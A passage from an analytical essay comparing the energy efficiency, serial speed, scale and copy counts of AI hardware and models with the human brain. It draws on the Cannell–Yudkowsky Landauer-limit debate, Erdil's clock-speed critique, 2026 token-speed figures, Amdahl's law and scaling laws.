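Cannell then adds the cost of wiring, meaning the fibres that carry signals between neurons. He pictures a wire as a chain of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that pass a bit along. Each tile has to spend between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt to keep the bit from dissolving into noise. At the higher figure, sending one bit costs about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). At the lower figure it costs 10. The brain has about a million kilometres of fibres, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, which he assumes carry 10 bits a second on average:

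10 bits/s × 10¹⁸ nm × 10⁻¹⁹ J per bit per nm = 1 W

The figure would be nearer 0.1 watts if the signals were less reliable. By the upper estimates, synapses and wiring together need at least 2 watts. The brain runs on 20 watts, which is within about one order of magnitude of that minimum.

The synapse calculation removes most of Yudkowsky's gap by raising the minimum from 3 × 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻¹⁵ joules. This result depends heavily on the assumption that synapses have 8 bits of precision, but Cannell reports direct measurements that average only about 5 bits. The number of particles needed rises with the square of the number of levels, so a 5-bit value, which has 32 levels, needs about 1,000 particles, 64 times fewer than an 8-bit value. Cannell argues that synapses vary and that the most precise ones use most of the energy. He also chose 8 bits because artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits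 per connection to learn.

To defend the calculation, Cannell points out that about 100,000 ions do cross the membrane when a typical synapse passes on a signal. This supports his description of synapses, but it doesn't show that another kind of device would need as many.

### The prize debate of 2023

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell (2023) used this analysis to accuse Yudkowsky of misunderstanding the Landauer limit. Within days, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was sympathetic to Cannell's ideas and had given a talk on them, offered a prize for checking the physics. More than a hundred comments followed, and three participants won $150 each. Cannell contributed part of the prize money.

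In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, one winner, who writes as DaemonicSigil (2023), disputed the calculation for synapses and argued that physics does not require a machine to multiply with a noisy flow of charge. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally need erase no more than 16 bits, which takes about 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's figure of about 6,000. DaemonicSigil also rejected Cannell's view that erasing a bit reliably must use about 50 times the Landauer limit. A device may need that much energy to hold the bit securely, but it can in principle recover most of the energy when it erases the bit.

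Cannell answered that this holds only for reversible computers, which avoid wasting energy and which hardly anyone is trying to build. In a conventional computer, each switch loses its energy every time it operates, and a multiplier contains thousands of switches. He agreed that he should have been more careful to write "limits for conventional computation". This was a large concession, because the claim that the brain is near the thermodynamic limit sounds like a law of nature, but a limit on conventional computers could be bypassed by inventing a practical unconventional one.

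Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and another of the winners, argued in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that the minimum energy needed to move a bit is zero. As an example, all the data stored on Earth travels around the sun every year using practically no energy. He also argued that when the voltage at one end of a short wire on a chip rises, the voltage along the whole wire rises almost at once. The wire therefore doesn't act as a row of one-nanometre tiles, each copying a bit from its neighbour, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply at each nanometre.

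Real chips lose about as much energy as Cannell's model predicts, which Byrnes attributes to wires and transistors needing different voltages. A wire could carry a signal reliably at about 0.7 millivolts, but ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch. Engineers use the higher voltage for both, and the energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose around half a million times more energy than they would at 0.7 millivolts. Byrnes's rough estimate for such a chip happens to be close to Cannell's figure, so the match with real chips that impressed Cannell doesn't confirm his model.

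Byrnes describes several ways to close the gap, including tiny converters that raise the voltage just before each transistor and mechanical switches that work at very low voltages. Laboratories have demonstrated some of these. He thinks the physics is sound but isn't counting on any of the ideas reaching commercial chips.

A commenter called spxtr supplied a counterexample made of ordinary metal. As *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* recounts, spxtr took the published specifications of a rigid coaxial cable and considered a length of 100 metres. If 1 watt of signal goes in at one end, 0.094 watts come out at the other and the remaining 0.906 watts turn into heat. Information theory gives the cable a capacity of about 160 billion bits per second. The loss is:

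0.906 J/s ÷ (1.6 × 10¹¹ bits/s) ÷ (10⁵ mm) ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre

Cannell's supposed minimum was about 10 femtojoules per millimetre, more than 150 times the loss calculated for the cable. The calculation assumes an ideal receiver, and a cable like this is far too thick to fit inside a chip. Still, the result shows that no general law requires signals in metal wires to lose 10 femtojoules per millimetre. According to spxtr, chips lose 10 to 100 femtojoules per millimetre because of many different engineering constraints.

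By the end, Gietelink Oldenziel had become "much more skeptical" of Cannell's position and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He described himself as a layman and had awarded the prizes for new and substantial arguments, so his verdict matters less than the arguments themselves, which are convincing about the wires.

### Which limit the brain is near

Much of the dispute comes down to the choice of minimum. If the brain uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, the possible comparisons look like this:

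| Minimum | Joules per operation | Brain's use as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Erase one bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 7 million |
| Erase 16 bits, as DaemonicSigil counts for an 8-bit multiplication | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 400,000 |
| Use a present-day multiplier design, with each erased bit at the Landauer limit | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 10,000 |
| Use about 65,000 noisy charge carriers, as Cannell assumes | 10⁻¹⁵ | 20 |

Yudkowsky is right that physics leaves room for far more efficient computers. Cannell's estimate of the minimum energy is close to what the brain uses partly because he assumes the brain's method of computing, a noisy flow of charge. His figure is better read as evidence that the brain is efficient for a device of its kind.

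The debate does not affect one part of Cannell's case, because it depends on how much energy real chips lose, not on why they lose it. Computers usually store a network's connection strengths in memory chips some distance from the processor. Cannell estimates that a network with as many connections as the brain would hold about 10¹⁵ bits. Fetching all of them once over 3 centimetres of wire would take about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A synapse stores its connection strength where it uses it, so the brain only has to send neurons' signals over long distances, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of these than connection strengths. Gietelink Oldenziel still found many of Cannell's points about such design trade-offs sensible and important.

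### Energy per operation in AI chips

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. That is 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, 35 times the brain's figure. At 8-bit precision, which is closer to that of a synapse, the chip is about twice as fast and the ratio falls to about 18. The later B200 performs about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second on 1,000 watts, using 11 times the brain's energy per operation. These figures assume peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach, and exclude the power used by cooling and the rest of the computer.

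The comparison of energy efficiency depends more on the estimate of the brain's computing power than on the choice of chip. If Carlsmith's low figure of 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, an H100 uses a third as much energy per operation as the brain does. If it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead, the brain is 3,500 times as energy-efficient as the chip.

The comparison is worse for machines when memory is included. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing Cannell's 10¹⁵ bits would take about 1,600 of them, which together draw over a megawatt. Running a single copy of the network would leave most of their computing power idle. Running many copies at once would divide the power among them, since each number fetched from memory can be used by every copy. Current AI models need less memory because they have far fewer connections than a brain.

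### Energy for a whole task

The energy a brain or a computer uses on a task depends on the number of operations as well as the energy per operation, and one may need far fewer operations than the other. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (864 joules), including cooling and idle machines. Bond University's *How much energy do we expend using our brains* estimates that the brain uses about 0.3 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 12.5 watts, which is somewhat below the usual figure of 20 watts. At 12.5 to 20 watts, a brain takes 43 to 69 seconds to use as much energy as the median prompt.

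If a person would need ten minutes to write an equally good answer, the person's brain uses about 9 to 14 times as much energy as the machine. The machine uses less because it does much less computation. On an H100, 864 joules is enough for about 10¹⁵ operations, which the brain performs in one second by Carlsmith's central estimate. The rest of the body adds to the human total. According to Bond University, an average adult takes in about 8,700 kilojoules a day, or 100 watts.

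Harder jobs can reverse the result. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimated that an average result in OpenAI's October release of mathematics used very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computation. At an assumed $2 an hour for H100 chips, each result took 50 to 500 chip-hours, or 35 to 350 kilowatt-hours. A mathematician's brain uses that much energy in about four months to three years. Mathematicians sometimes spend that long on a problem, so the two may use roughly the same amount of energy. But the estimate covers only successes, and OpenAI published results on fewer than a tenth of the problems it posed. If each failure used as much energy as a success, the energy per result was about ten times higher.

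These calculations exclude the energy used to train the machine and to raise and educate the person. A company can spread the energy of one training run over billions of uses, but a person's education trains only one brain.

### Using more power

A brain can use only the energy its body supplies, but a machine's owner can buy more electricity. Several commenters on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* made this objection to Cannell. One recalled an earlier exchange about birds, which may use fewer calories per mile than a jet but cannot fly as fast or carry its passengers. Another suggested that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory.

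A commenter on the prize post noted that a powerful desktop computer draws about 1 kilowatt, a single data centre rack draws about 10, and many existing data centres could fit a megawatt system. A megawatt is as much power as 50,000 brains use. It can run about 1,400 H100 chips, with a combined 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 1,400 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Even if the brain's tasks required 100 times his estimate, the system would have 14 times the computing power needed.

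Electricity is also cheap compared with AI chips and skilled labor. An H100 running at full power all year uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, which costs around $600 at 10 cents each. The chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a skilled worker's salary is usually higher still. Making the chip as efficient as a brain would save its owner less than $600 a year.

Cannell accepts that AI can surpass people. He replied to critics that building more chips takes time and money, and that very large clusters deliver less computation per dollar. He also expects energy to become a larger share of the cost as AI spreads. Inefficiency would then limit how many machines can run more than it limits how capable each one can be. A million systems that each drew a megawatt would use more than a quarter of the world's electricity, while a million human brains need only 20 megawatts.

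## Whether machines think faster

A machine's owner can use extra computing power to run one system faster, not only to run more systems. Premise 3 includes the claim that machines do not share the brain's limit on speed. Defenders of this claim often compare a chip's clock speed with a neuron's firing rate.

### The clock-rate argument

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the calculation in their 2025 book and explain it in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* A transistor can switch on and off billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Take one billion for the transistor, and suppose that doing the work of one spike takes 1,000 switches in a row:

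10⁹ switches per second ÷ 1,000 switches per spike = 10⁶ spikes' worth of work per second

10⁶ ÷ 100 spikes per second = 10,000

At 10,000 times human speed, a machine would do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes. If fast neurons fire 300 times a second, which fits Carlsmith's figure of "hundreds" better, the speed ratio falls to about 3,300.

The 1,000 switches happen in series, each depending on the one before. Yudkowsky and Soares picture hundreds of transistors that together represent how strongly a neuron is firing. The transistors change state 1,000 times as the pulse travels and 999 interactions alter its strength. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this assumption very generous to the brain. It leaves out the steps that determine whether the neuron fires at all, for which they know of no agreed figure. They would be surprised if that took well over 1,000 steps in series, because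 biological computation tends to be parallel.

They mean the calculation to show how quickly a machine could in principle do the abstract work of human-style thinking, using today's transistors as a lower bound on what physics allows. It does not predict how many transistor operations a faithful simulation of a neuron would need. The fastest design they describe is a circuit that records which neurons are firing and works out through fixed wiring which ones fire next. It would run at transistor speed, but they accept that it could not learn and is probably too crude to do what a brain does.

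### Erdil's objection

The comparison and its best-known reply both predate the book. In January 2024, Erdil objected in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that a chip finishes nothing useful in a single clock cycle. He used the example of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models.

A GPU's clock ticks roughly once a nanosecond, or a billionth of a second. On Nvidia's A100, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. With these and other delays, the chip takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, to do any matrix multiplication. This operation, which combines two grids of numbers, makes up most of a language model's computation. The chip gets close to its advertised speed only on larger multiplications, which take about 100 microseconds each.

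A large language model has around 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications that must happen one after the other. That makes 200 in a row for every token:

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

1 second ÷ 20 milliseconds = 50 tokens per second

Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the model cannot start on the next one early. At 20 milliseconds per token, it produces fifty tokens a second, which is not far above human reading speed. The chip can serve many users during the same 20 milliseconds, which raises its throughput (the total work it completes per second) but does not speed up any one chain of thought.

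Erdil adds that the brain's estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could run early-2024 language models at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concludes that those models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and that comparisons should use throughput instead.

Even GPUs could exceed his 50 tokens a second, because he allows 100 microseconds per multiplication on the assumption that the owner wants to keep the chip busy. At his own minimum of 4.5 microseconds, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second. Real systems would be slower, since the work would have to be spread over many chips that exchange data. Most of the chips' capacity would also sit idle, so the main obstacle would be cost.

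Throughput also helps less than serial speed when each discovery builds on the last, because extra researchers barely speed up such work. A commenter on Erdil's post made this point, saying that serial speed can fit decades of progress into a year more straightforwardly than throughput can.

### Faster chips and shorter chains

Several replies to Erdil concerned machines that nobody has built. An engineer who works on chips for running AI models proposed giving every connection in a network its own multiplier, much as every synapse in a brain has its own machinery. An H100 has about 564,000 multipliers, so a network with 175 billion connections would need as much silicon as 310,000 H100s. The engineer estimated that it would run one to two million times as fast as the brain, assuming one clock tick per layer and a brain that runs at one or two thousand steps a second. Later, the engineer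 allowed ten ticks per layer, which at the H100's clock rate gives about 175,000 times the brain's speed.

Erdil answered that a machine with 10¹⁵ multipliers, enough for one per synapse, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes more than three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a single clock for the whole machine could tick only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer replied that designers would use some 10,000 separate chips and put those that handle the same layer close together. Even without that fix, signals would cross the machine faster than they cross the brain. The brain's fastest fibres carry signals at around 100 metres a second, so crossing 15 centimetres of brain takes 1.5 milliseconds, about 450 times as long as light takes to travel a kilometre.

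Another reply was that a large amount of arithmetic can be done in few sequential steps. To multiply two matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, a machine with enough multipliers can do all the multiplications at once and then add the results in pairs. Each round of addition halves the number of results, so 14 rounds are enough. If every step takes ten ticks of a one-gigahertz clock, the 15 steps take 150 nanoseconds. A token that needs 200 such matrix multiplications in sequence then takes 30 microseconds, which gives about 33,000 tokens a second. This estimate ignores the time spent moving data, which is most of the difficulty in practice, but it shows that Erdil's figure is far from a physical limit.

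A commenter also estimated that a modern processor gives off about 1,000 watts of heat per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01, a ratio of 100,000. Chip designers usually exploit higher power density by raising the clock rate, so the commenter took the ratio as a sign that silicon could run the brain's computations far faster than the brain does. But if an H100 uses 35 times as much energy per operation as a brain, 100,000 times the power gives only about 3,000 times as many operations in the same volume, and those operations might run in parallel rather than in series.

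Readers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book had much the same dispute online in 2025. One critic rejected their calculation but withdrew the objection after another reader argued that the figure of 1,000 counts steps in series. One multiplication takes perhaps eight ticks, that reader said, so 1,000 ticks allow more than a hundred operations in a row. Other critics still disagreed, and one suggested that a spike might be equivalent to billions of transistor operations, but most of those could happen in parallel.

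Another critic estimated that an H100 needs a million clock cycles to advance a group of 7,000 interconnected neurons by one spike, which would make the chip only about ten times as fast as the brain. But the critic counted the arithmetic for multiplying two 7,000 by 7,000 matrices. One step of such a network multiplies one matrix of connections by a list of 7,000 numbers, which takes about 7,000 times less arithmetic.

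The clock-rate calculation still holds as a loose estimate of the serial speed that physics permits. It cannot predict the speed of any existing system, because that depends on how many steps the software needs and how far the data has to travel. Some people who reject the calculation still expect machines to be much faster than people. One commenter on Erdil's post thought that AI would eventually do everything a start-up founder does, from reading up on tax law to redesigning a product, 10 to 100 times faster than a person wherever it did not have to wait for others.

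### Token speeds in 2026

Erdil's figure still describes ordinary service well. Vercel, a cloud company, lists OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* at a standard speed of 47 tokens a second. But customers can now buy much higher speeds.

On 13 August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. The service uses chips from Cerebras, each made from a whole silicon wafer about the size of a dinner plate. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs generate GPT-6 Astra's tokens up to eight times faster than in standard mode. If the standard speed is 47 tokens a second, the faster speed is up to about 380.

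Larger models can also run fast. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Cerebras runs Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, at 981 tokens a second. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured that speed and found it was 6.7 times that of the fastest GPU-based cloud provider and 23 times the median.

The highest speed comes from a much smaller model. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds the parameters of one model permanently into a chip, so the chip never has to fetch them from memory. Its first product runs Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters that Meta released in July 2024. Willison's *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (2026) notes that Taalas stores each parameter in only three or six bits, which makes it less precise. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) puts the speed at 16,960 tokens a second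 and the power at about 200 watts, about as much as ten human brains use.

People speak at about 150 words a minute, which is 2.5 words or roughly 3.3 tokens a second. Measured against that, the speeds are:

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 47 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast on Nvidia GPUs | up to about 380 | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast on Cerebras | up to 750 | 225 |
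| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 290 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | 16,960 | 5,100 |

The Taalas chip comes within a factor of two of Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 10,000, but it runs a model far too weak to do a person's work. The fastest strong models are still one or two orders of magnitude below that figure.

These speeds are probably far below the limit. Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* starts from a test in which Cerebras hardware ran a 70-billion-parameter model at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in about 1.5 seconds. He lists ways to go faster, such as programming languages that need fewer tokens, shorter chains of reasoning, models with fewer layers, chips run hotter at higher clock speeds, and chips with one model's parameters built in. He would not be surprised if combining all of these cut the time to 10 milliseconds. Taalas has since put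 chips with built-in parameters on sale, but nobody has combined all of these methods, and some would make a model worse.

### Why tokens are a poor unit of thought

A language model that produces text at 225 times the speed of human speech does not necessarily think 225 times as fast as a person. A token rate measures how fast a system produces text, and a person can think for a minute without producing any. Speech is also limited by how fast the mouth can move, and language models don't have that limit.

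The amount of computation per token also differs. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a speaker's brain performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per token of speech. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its parameters per token, at roughly two operations each, or 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, so the brain does about 5,000 times as much. Even at 981 tokens a second, one stream of Kimi's output uses only about a sixteenth of the brain's estimated computing power, so the model is still slower than a person by Erdil's preferred measure. This comparison may overstate the brain's advantage, since a speaker's brain also handles sight, balance and breathing, and its computing power could be below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

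Token rate is an unreliable measure of speed even between two machines. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. A model that needs half the tokens finishes in half the time at the same token rate. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) gives an example from Cerebras's own tests. The Ultrafast version of GPT-5.6 Sol produces tokens 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but it finished Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, seven times as fast, with comparable accuracy. It took 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude took 78 hours and 27 minutes.

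It is better to time a person and a machine on the same task. One commenter on Erdil's post suggested using the hardest tasks both can do, and judged that the language models of 2024 were 10 to 100 times faster than people by that test. The result depends heavily on the task. Erdil pointed out that a computer's lead over people is about ten orders of magnitude for multiplying long numbers but little more than one for writing text, and that speed tends to fall as tasks get harder.

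A machine can also match human performance while thinking more slowly. Erdil gives the example of chess in 1997, when programs on home computers could play at the level of the best humans only if they had far more time to think. Another commenter disputed the example for games in which both sides get extra time, arguing that people used the time better than the programs because they searched fewer moves and chose them more carefully.

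### What speed costs

The main limit on a GPU's speed is the time it takes to fetch a large model's parameters from separate memory. Er explains that the chip has to fetch them again for each new token. If the parameters take up 100 gigabytes and the memory can deliver 3,000 gigabytes a second, each token takes at least a thirtieth of a second, however fast the chip can multiply. If the chip uses the parameters for 100 users each time it fetches them, total output rises to up to 3,000 tokens a second, but each user still gets at most 30.

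Cerebras avoids most of this traffic by putting 44 gigabytes of very fast memory on each wafer. Kimi's trillion parameters, at four bits each, take up 500 gigabytes and would fill more than 11 wafers. According to VentureBeat, Cerebras uses about 20 of its systems to run the model. The wafers work on different users' tokens at the same time, which keeps the hardware in use. But the company told VentureBeat that it could not offer six other large models at the same time, and that it gave priority to its biggest customers because capacity was short.

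Taalas gives up flexibility instead. Any change to the model beyond small add-on adjustments requires a new chip, which is a serious drawback when companies replace their leading models every few months. The chip maker AMD still agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas. At eight billion parameters per chip, a model the size of Kimi would need 125 chips, and passing data between them would take up some of the time saved.

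*Flagship models*, OpenAI's price list, shows that buyers pay more for speed. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens at standard speed. Ultrafast costs three times as much until the end of February 2027 and six times as much from March. Customers who can wait up to eight hours get 40% off the standard price, so from March Ultrafast will cost ten times as much per token as the delayed service. Part of the markup may reflect scarcity. Cerebras told VentureBeat that its prices for other models were in the middle to upper range of what GPU providers charge, not many times higher.

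The other way to gain speed on a given chip is to use a smaller model with fewer layers, which usually gives worse answers. Ultrafast uses better hardware to give customers the same model at a higher speed, and OpenAI presents this as an escape from the tradeoff between speed and quality. The tradeoff remains, however, because a smaller model would run even faster on the same wafers.

Speed can sometimes make up for lower quality. Gwern suggests running ten copies of a small, fast model in parallel and having another pick the best answer, which might match a slower model ten times the size. This works where a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce, as with a program that can be tested. It would help less with an essay or a business plan.

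### When part of a job cannot go faster

Most jobs include some work that faster thinking does not shorten. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how strongly this limits the whole. If a fraction p of a job's time goes on work that becomes s times faster, and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose thinking takes up 90% of a job and becomes 10,000 times faster:

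1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10,000) ≈ 10

If thinking takes up 90% of a job, a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster finishes the job only about ten times faster, because the other 10% takes as long as before. Infinitely fast thinking would scarcely improve on that. If thinking took up 99% of the job, the same machine would finish it about 99 times faster. Beyond a certain point, the speedup depends much more on how much of the work stays slow than on how fast the machine thinks.

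Cerebras's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol seem to show the effect on a small scale. The Ultrafast mode generates tokens up to 14 times as fast, but Er reports that it completed whole tasks only 5.6 times as fast on GDP-Val, a test of professional work. If token generation was 14 times faster throughout, the formula implies that it took up about 88% of the original time. Steps such as running programs and opening files would account for the other 12%. Even instant token generation would then have made the tasks less than nine times faster.

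Physical work causes longer delays. The engineer who answered Erdil imagined an AI that does ten years of engine design in a day. It produces 1,000 candidate designs, factories build all of them in parallel over a month, and another month of testing at high heat and load simulates years of use. Ten rounds take about 20 months, compared with 100 years for human designers. The whole process is about 60 times faster, although the thinking is 3,650 times faster.

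Another commenter objected that a fast thinker would not follow the human procedure. It could spend the equivalent of centuries of human thought on building better simulations, choosing the most informative experiments, and designing things that are quick to test. Fruit flies, for example, can double their total mass every two days, so a biological project might need far less waiting than an engine. The criticism is fair because Amdahl's law assumes a fixed division of the job, and a faster thinker might replace slow work with thought. The engineer replied that simulations already run on fast computers and would gain perhaps another factor of ten from special chips. Simulations also need data, and published experiments are often too vague or incomplete to supply it. Thinking should therefore replace more testing in software than in medicine, where nobody can yet simulate a human body well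 enough to skip trials.

Even in software, writing the code may take up only a small part of a project. AI took less than two weeks to translate the 500,000-line program that Genewein and colleagues mention. A commenter on Erdil's post calculated that a model producing 50 tokens a second can write about 18,000 lines of code an hour. At that rate, a single stream of output could have produced 500,000 lines in about 28 hours. The rest of the time probably went on tests, corrections and discarded drafts, and AI can speed up some of that work too.

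A modest speedup can be enough for some purposes. One participant in the discussion of Erdil's post, who expects AI to accelerate AI research, accepted Amdahl's law but said the argument needs progress only ten times faster than today's, not infinitely faster. Much of AI research happens on computers, so it may involve less waiting than engine design. OpenAI reports that its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and that with Ultrafast they are beginning to fit several rounds into one working day. A large training run would still take weeks, even if the model that planned it could think much faster.

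In a contest, a small lead in speed can decide who wins. Gwern gives the example of a robot hand with a high-speed camera, which wins every game of rock-paper-scissors because it sees the opponent's hand forming and responds in time. In automated share trading, a firm that is a nanosecond faster may win most of the trades. Winning either contest takes speed and very little intelligence. Negotiating a treaty is different, because the other side will take days to consult its own government however fast the machine replies.

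## Larger models and many copies

Extra computing power can run a mind faster, make it larger, or run more minds at once. Larger models and additional copies use the same chips, so if a model ten times as large needs ten times the computation, the same hardware can run only a tenth as many copies.

### Limits on brain size

If a human brain were twice as long, wide and tall, it would have eight times the volume. At the same power per cubic centimetre, it would use 160 watts, more than an average adult's whole body uses. Signals would take twice as long to cross it unless the fibres were thicker, and thicker fibres would leave less room for neurons. A baby's head would also be twice as wide at birth.

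Larger animals have larger brains. In 2014 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in an elephant's brain, more than twice the human number. But nearly 98% of them were in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. So a bigger brain is biologically possible, but adding neurons to just any region doesn't produce human abilities.

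Machines can be made larger than brains because their size is not limited by the birth canal and their owners can buy more electricity. Signal delay still applies, though over much longer distances. The brain's fastest fibres take about 1.5 milliseconds to carry a signal across it, and light in a glass fibre travels 300 kilometres in that time. A machine 300 kilometres wide would therefore have the same crossing time as a brain. If each step needed data from the far side, the machine could not take a million steps a second, so designers have to keep most communication local.

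The volume of data is a more immediate problem, because a model too large for one chip has to be divided among many. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI hardware, fitted its calculations to 111 test runs of a large model on Nvidia chips. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory speed. The second figure includes time lost in passing data between chips. That loss of speed is substantial, but it doesn't stop anyone from building a larger machine.

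### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its prediction error is called the "loss". If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, and the model's loss is the average over many tokens. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power law in model size, training data and computation, so multiplying any one of these by ten cuts the loss by a fixed percentage, provided the other two are large enough not to limit performance.

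In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used version:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are avoidable, and shrink as the model and its training text grow. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. The first row below is the model Hoffmann's team trained, and each later row has ten times the parameters and ten times the text:

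| Parameters | Training tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Avoidable loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.12 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 0.06 | 1.75 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation halves the avoidable loss, so the second increase takes a hundred times as much computation as the first and reduces the loss by half as much. Researchers at Epoch AI later found that the published constants fitted the data poorly, but with their corrected values, each hundredfold increase still removes only a little more than half of the avoidable loss.

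Text is also a constraint. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is around 300 trillion tokens, and the model in a fourth row would need nearly five times that. Developers would have to generate the rest or train the model in some other way.

The fall from 1.94 to 1.81 looks tiny. It means that the probability the model typically gives to the right token rises from about 14% to 16%. One reason it can still matter is that most tokens are easy, and an average hides what happens on the hard ones. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and the model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 90%. The model has gone from hopeless to fairly reliable at arithmetic, yet its loss has fallen by only:

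ln(0.90/0.01) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.0045

Long tasks also magnify small differences in error rate. If a job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that errs on 2% of steps succeeds 13% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 1% raises that to 37%, and cutting it to 0.1% raises it to 90%. A model that can notice and fix its mistakes would do better at every error rate, and would gain less from each reduction in errors.

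A falling loss is weak evidence about any particular task, because average error could keep falling while performance at that task stalled below the human level. Scaling laws also describe one set of training methods, and better methods can achieve a lower loss than the laws predict. The evaluator METR calculated in November 2026 that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early that year than from 2022 through 2025.

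### Counting copies

A human adult takes decades to raise and educate. Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems could copy their own code. A fast network link of 100 gigabits per second could send all of Kimi K2.6's parameters in 40 seconds. Often the parameters don't need to be sent, because one stored set can serve hundreds of conversations at once. In that case, a "copy" is a separate running session of the model.

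Every copy starts with everything the model learned in training, so copies don't have to be trained one by one. Anything a copy learns while working stays in its own session unless it writes the information down for the others or the developer trains the model again.

The number that can run at once is:

number of copies = usable computation ÷ computation per copy

Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, that is 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If a third of that is usable, the usable total is 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

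The harder number is the one below the line. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, divides the computing power of whole civilisations by 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, and warns that this could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Carlsmith's range is wider still. For the one data centre, the choice makes this much difference:

| FLOP/s per copy | Basis | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of Carlsmith's count of spikes | 50 million |
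| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's central estimate | 500,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | Sharma's central estimate | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of Carlsmith's count of spikes | 5,000 |
| 10²¹ | Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that more is needed | None at full speed |

Estimates of how many human-level minds the same building could hold range from the population of a small town to roughly that of Spain. Sharma adds that these figures are upper limits on physical capacity and don't show whether anyone has the necessary software.

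Estimating how many copies of an existing model could run doesn't require guesses about brains. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second the 3.4 million most advanced Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. It found 20 billion with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but 500 million with 128,000, because the chips have to reread a stored record of the earlier text for every new token. At 35 tokens a second per session, the slowest speed the estimate allows, the chips could run about 570 million sessions with the shorter input or 14 million with the longer. The lower figure is the better guide for agents (models that work through tasks on their own, using tools), because they usually have to keep track of a lot of text.

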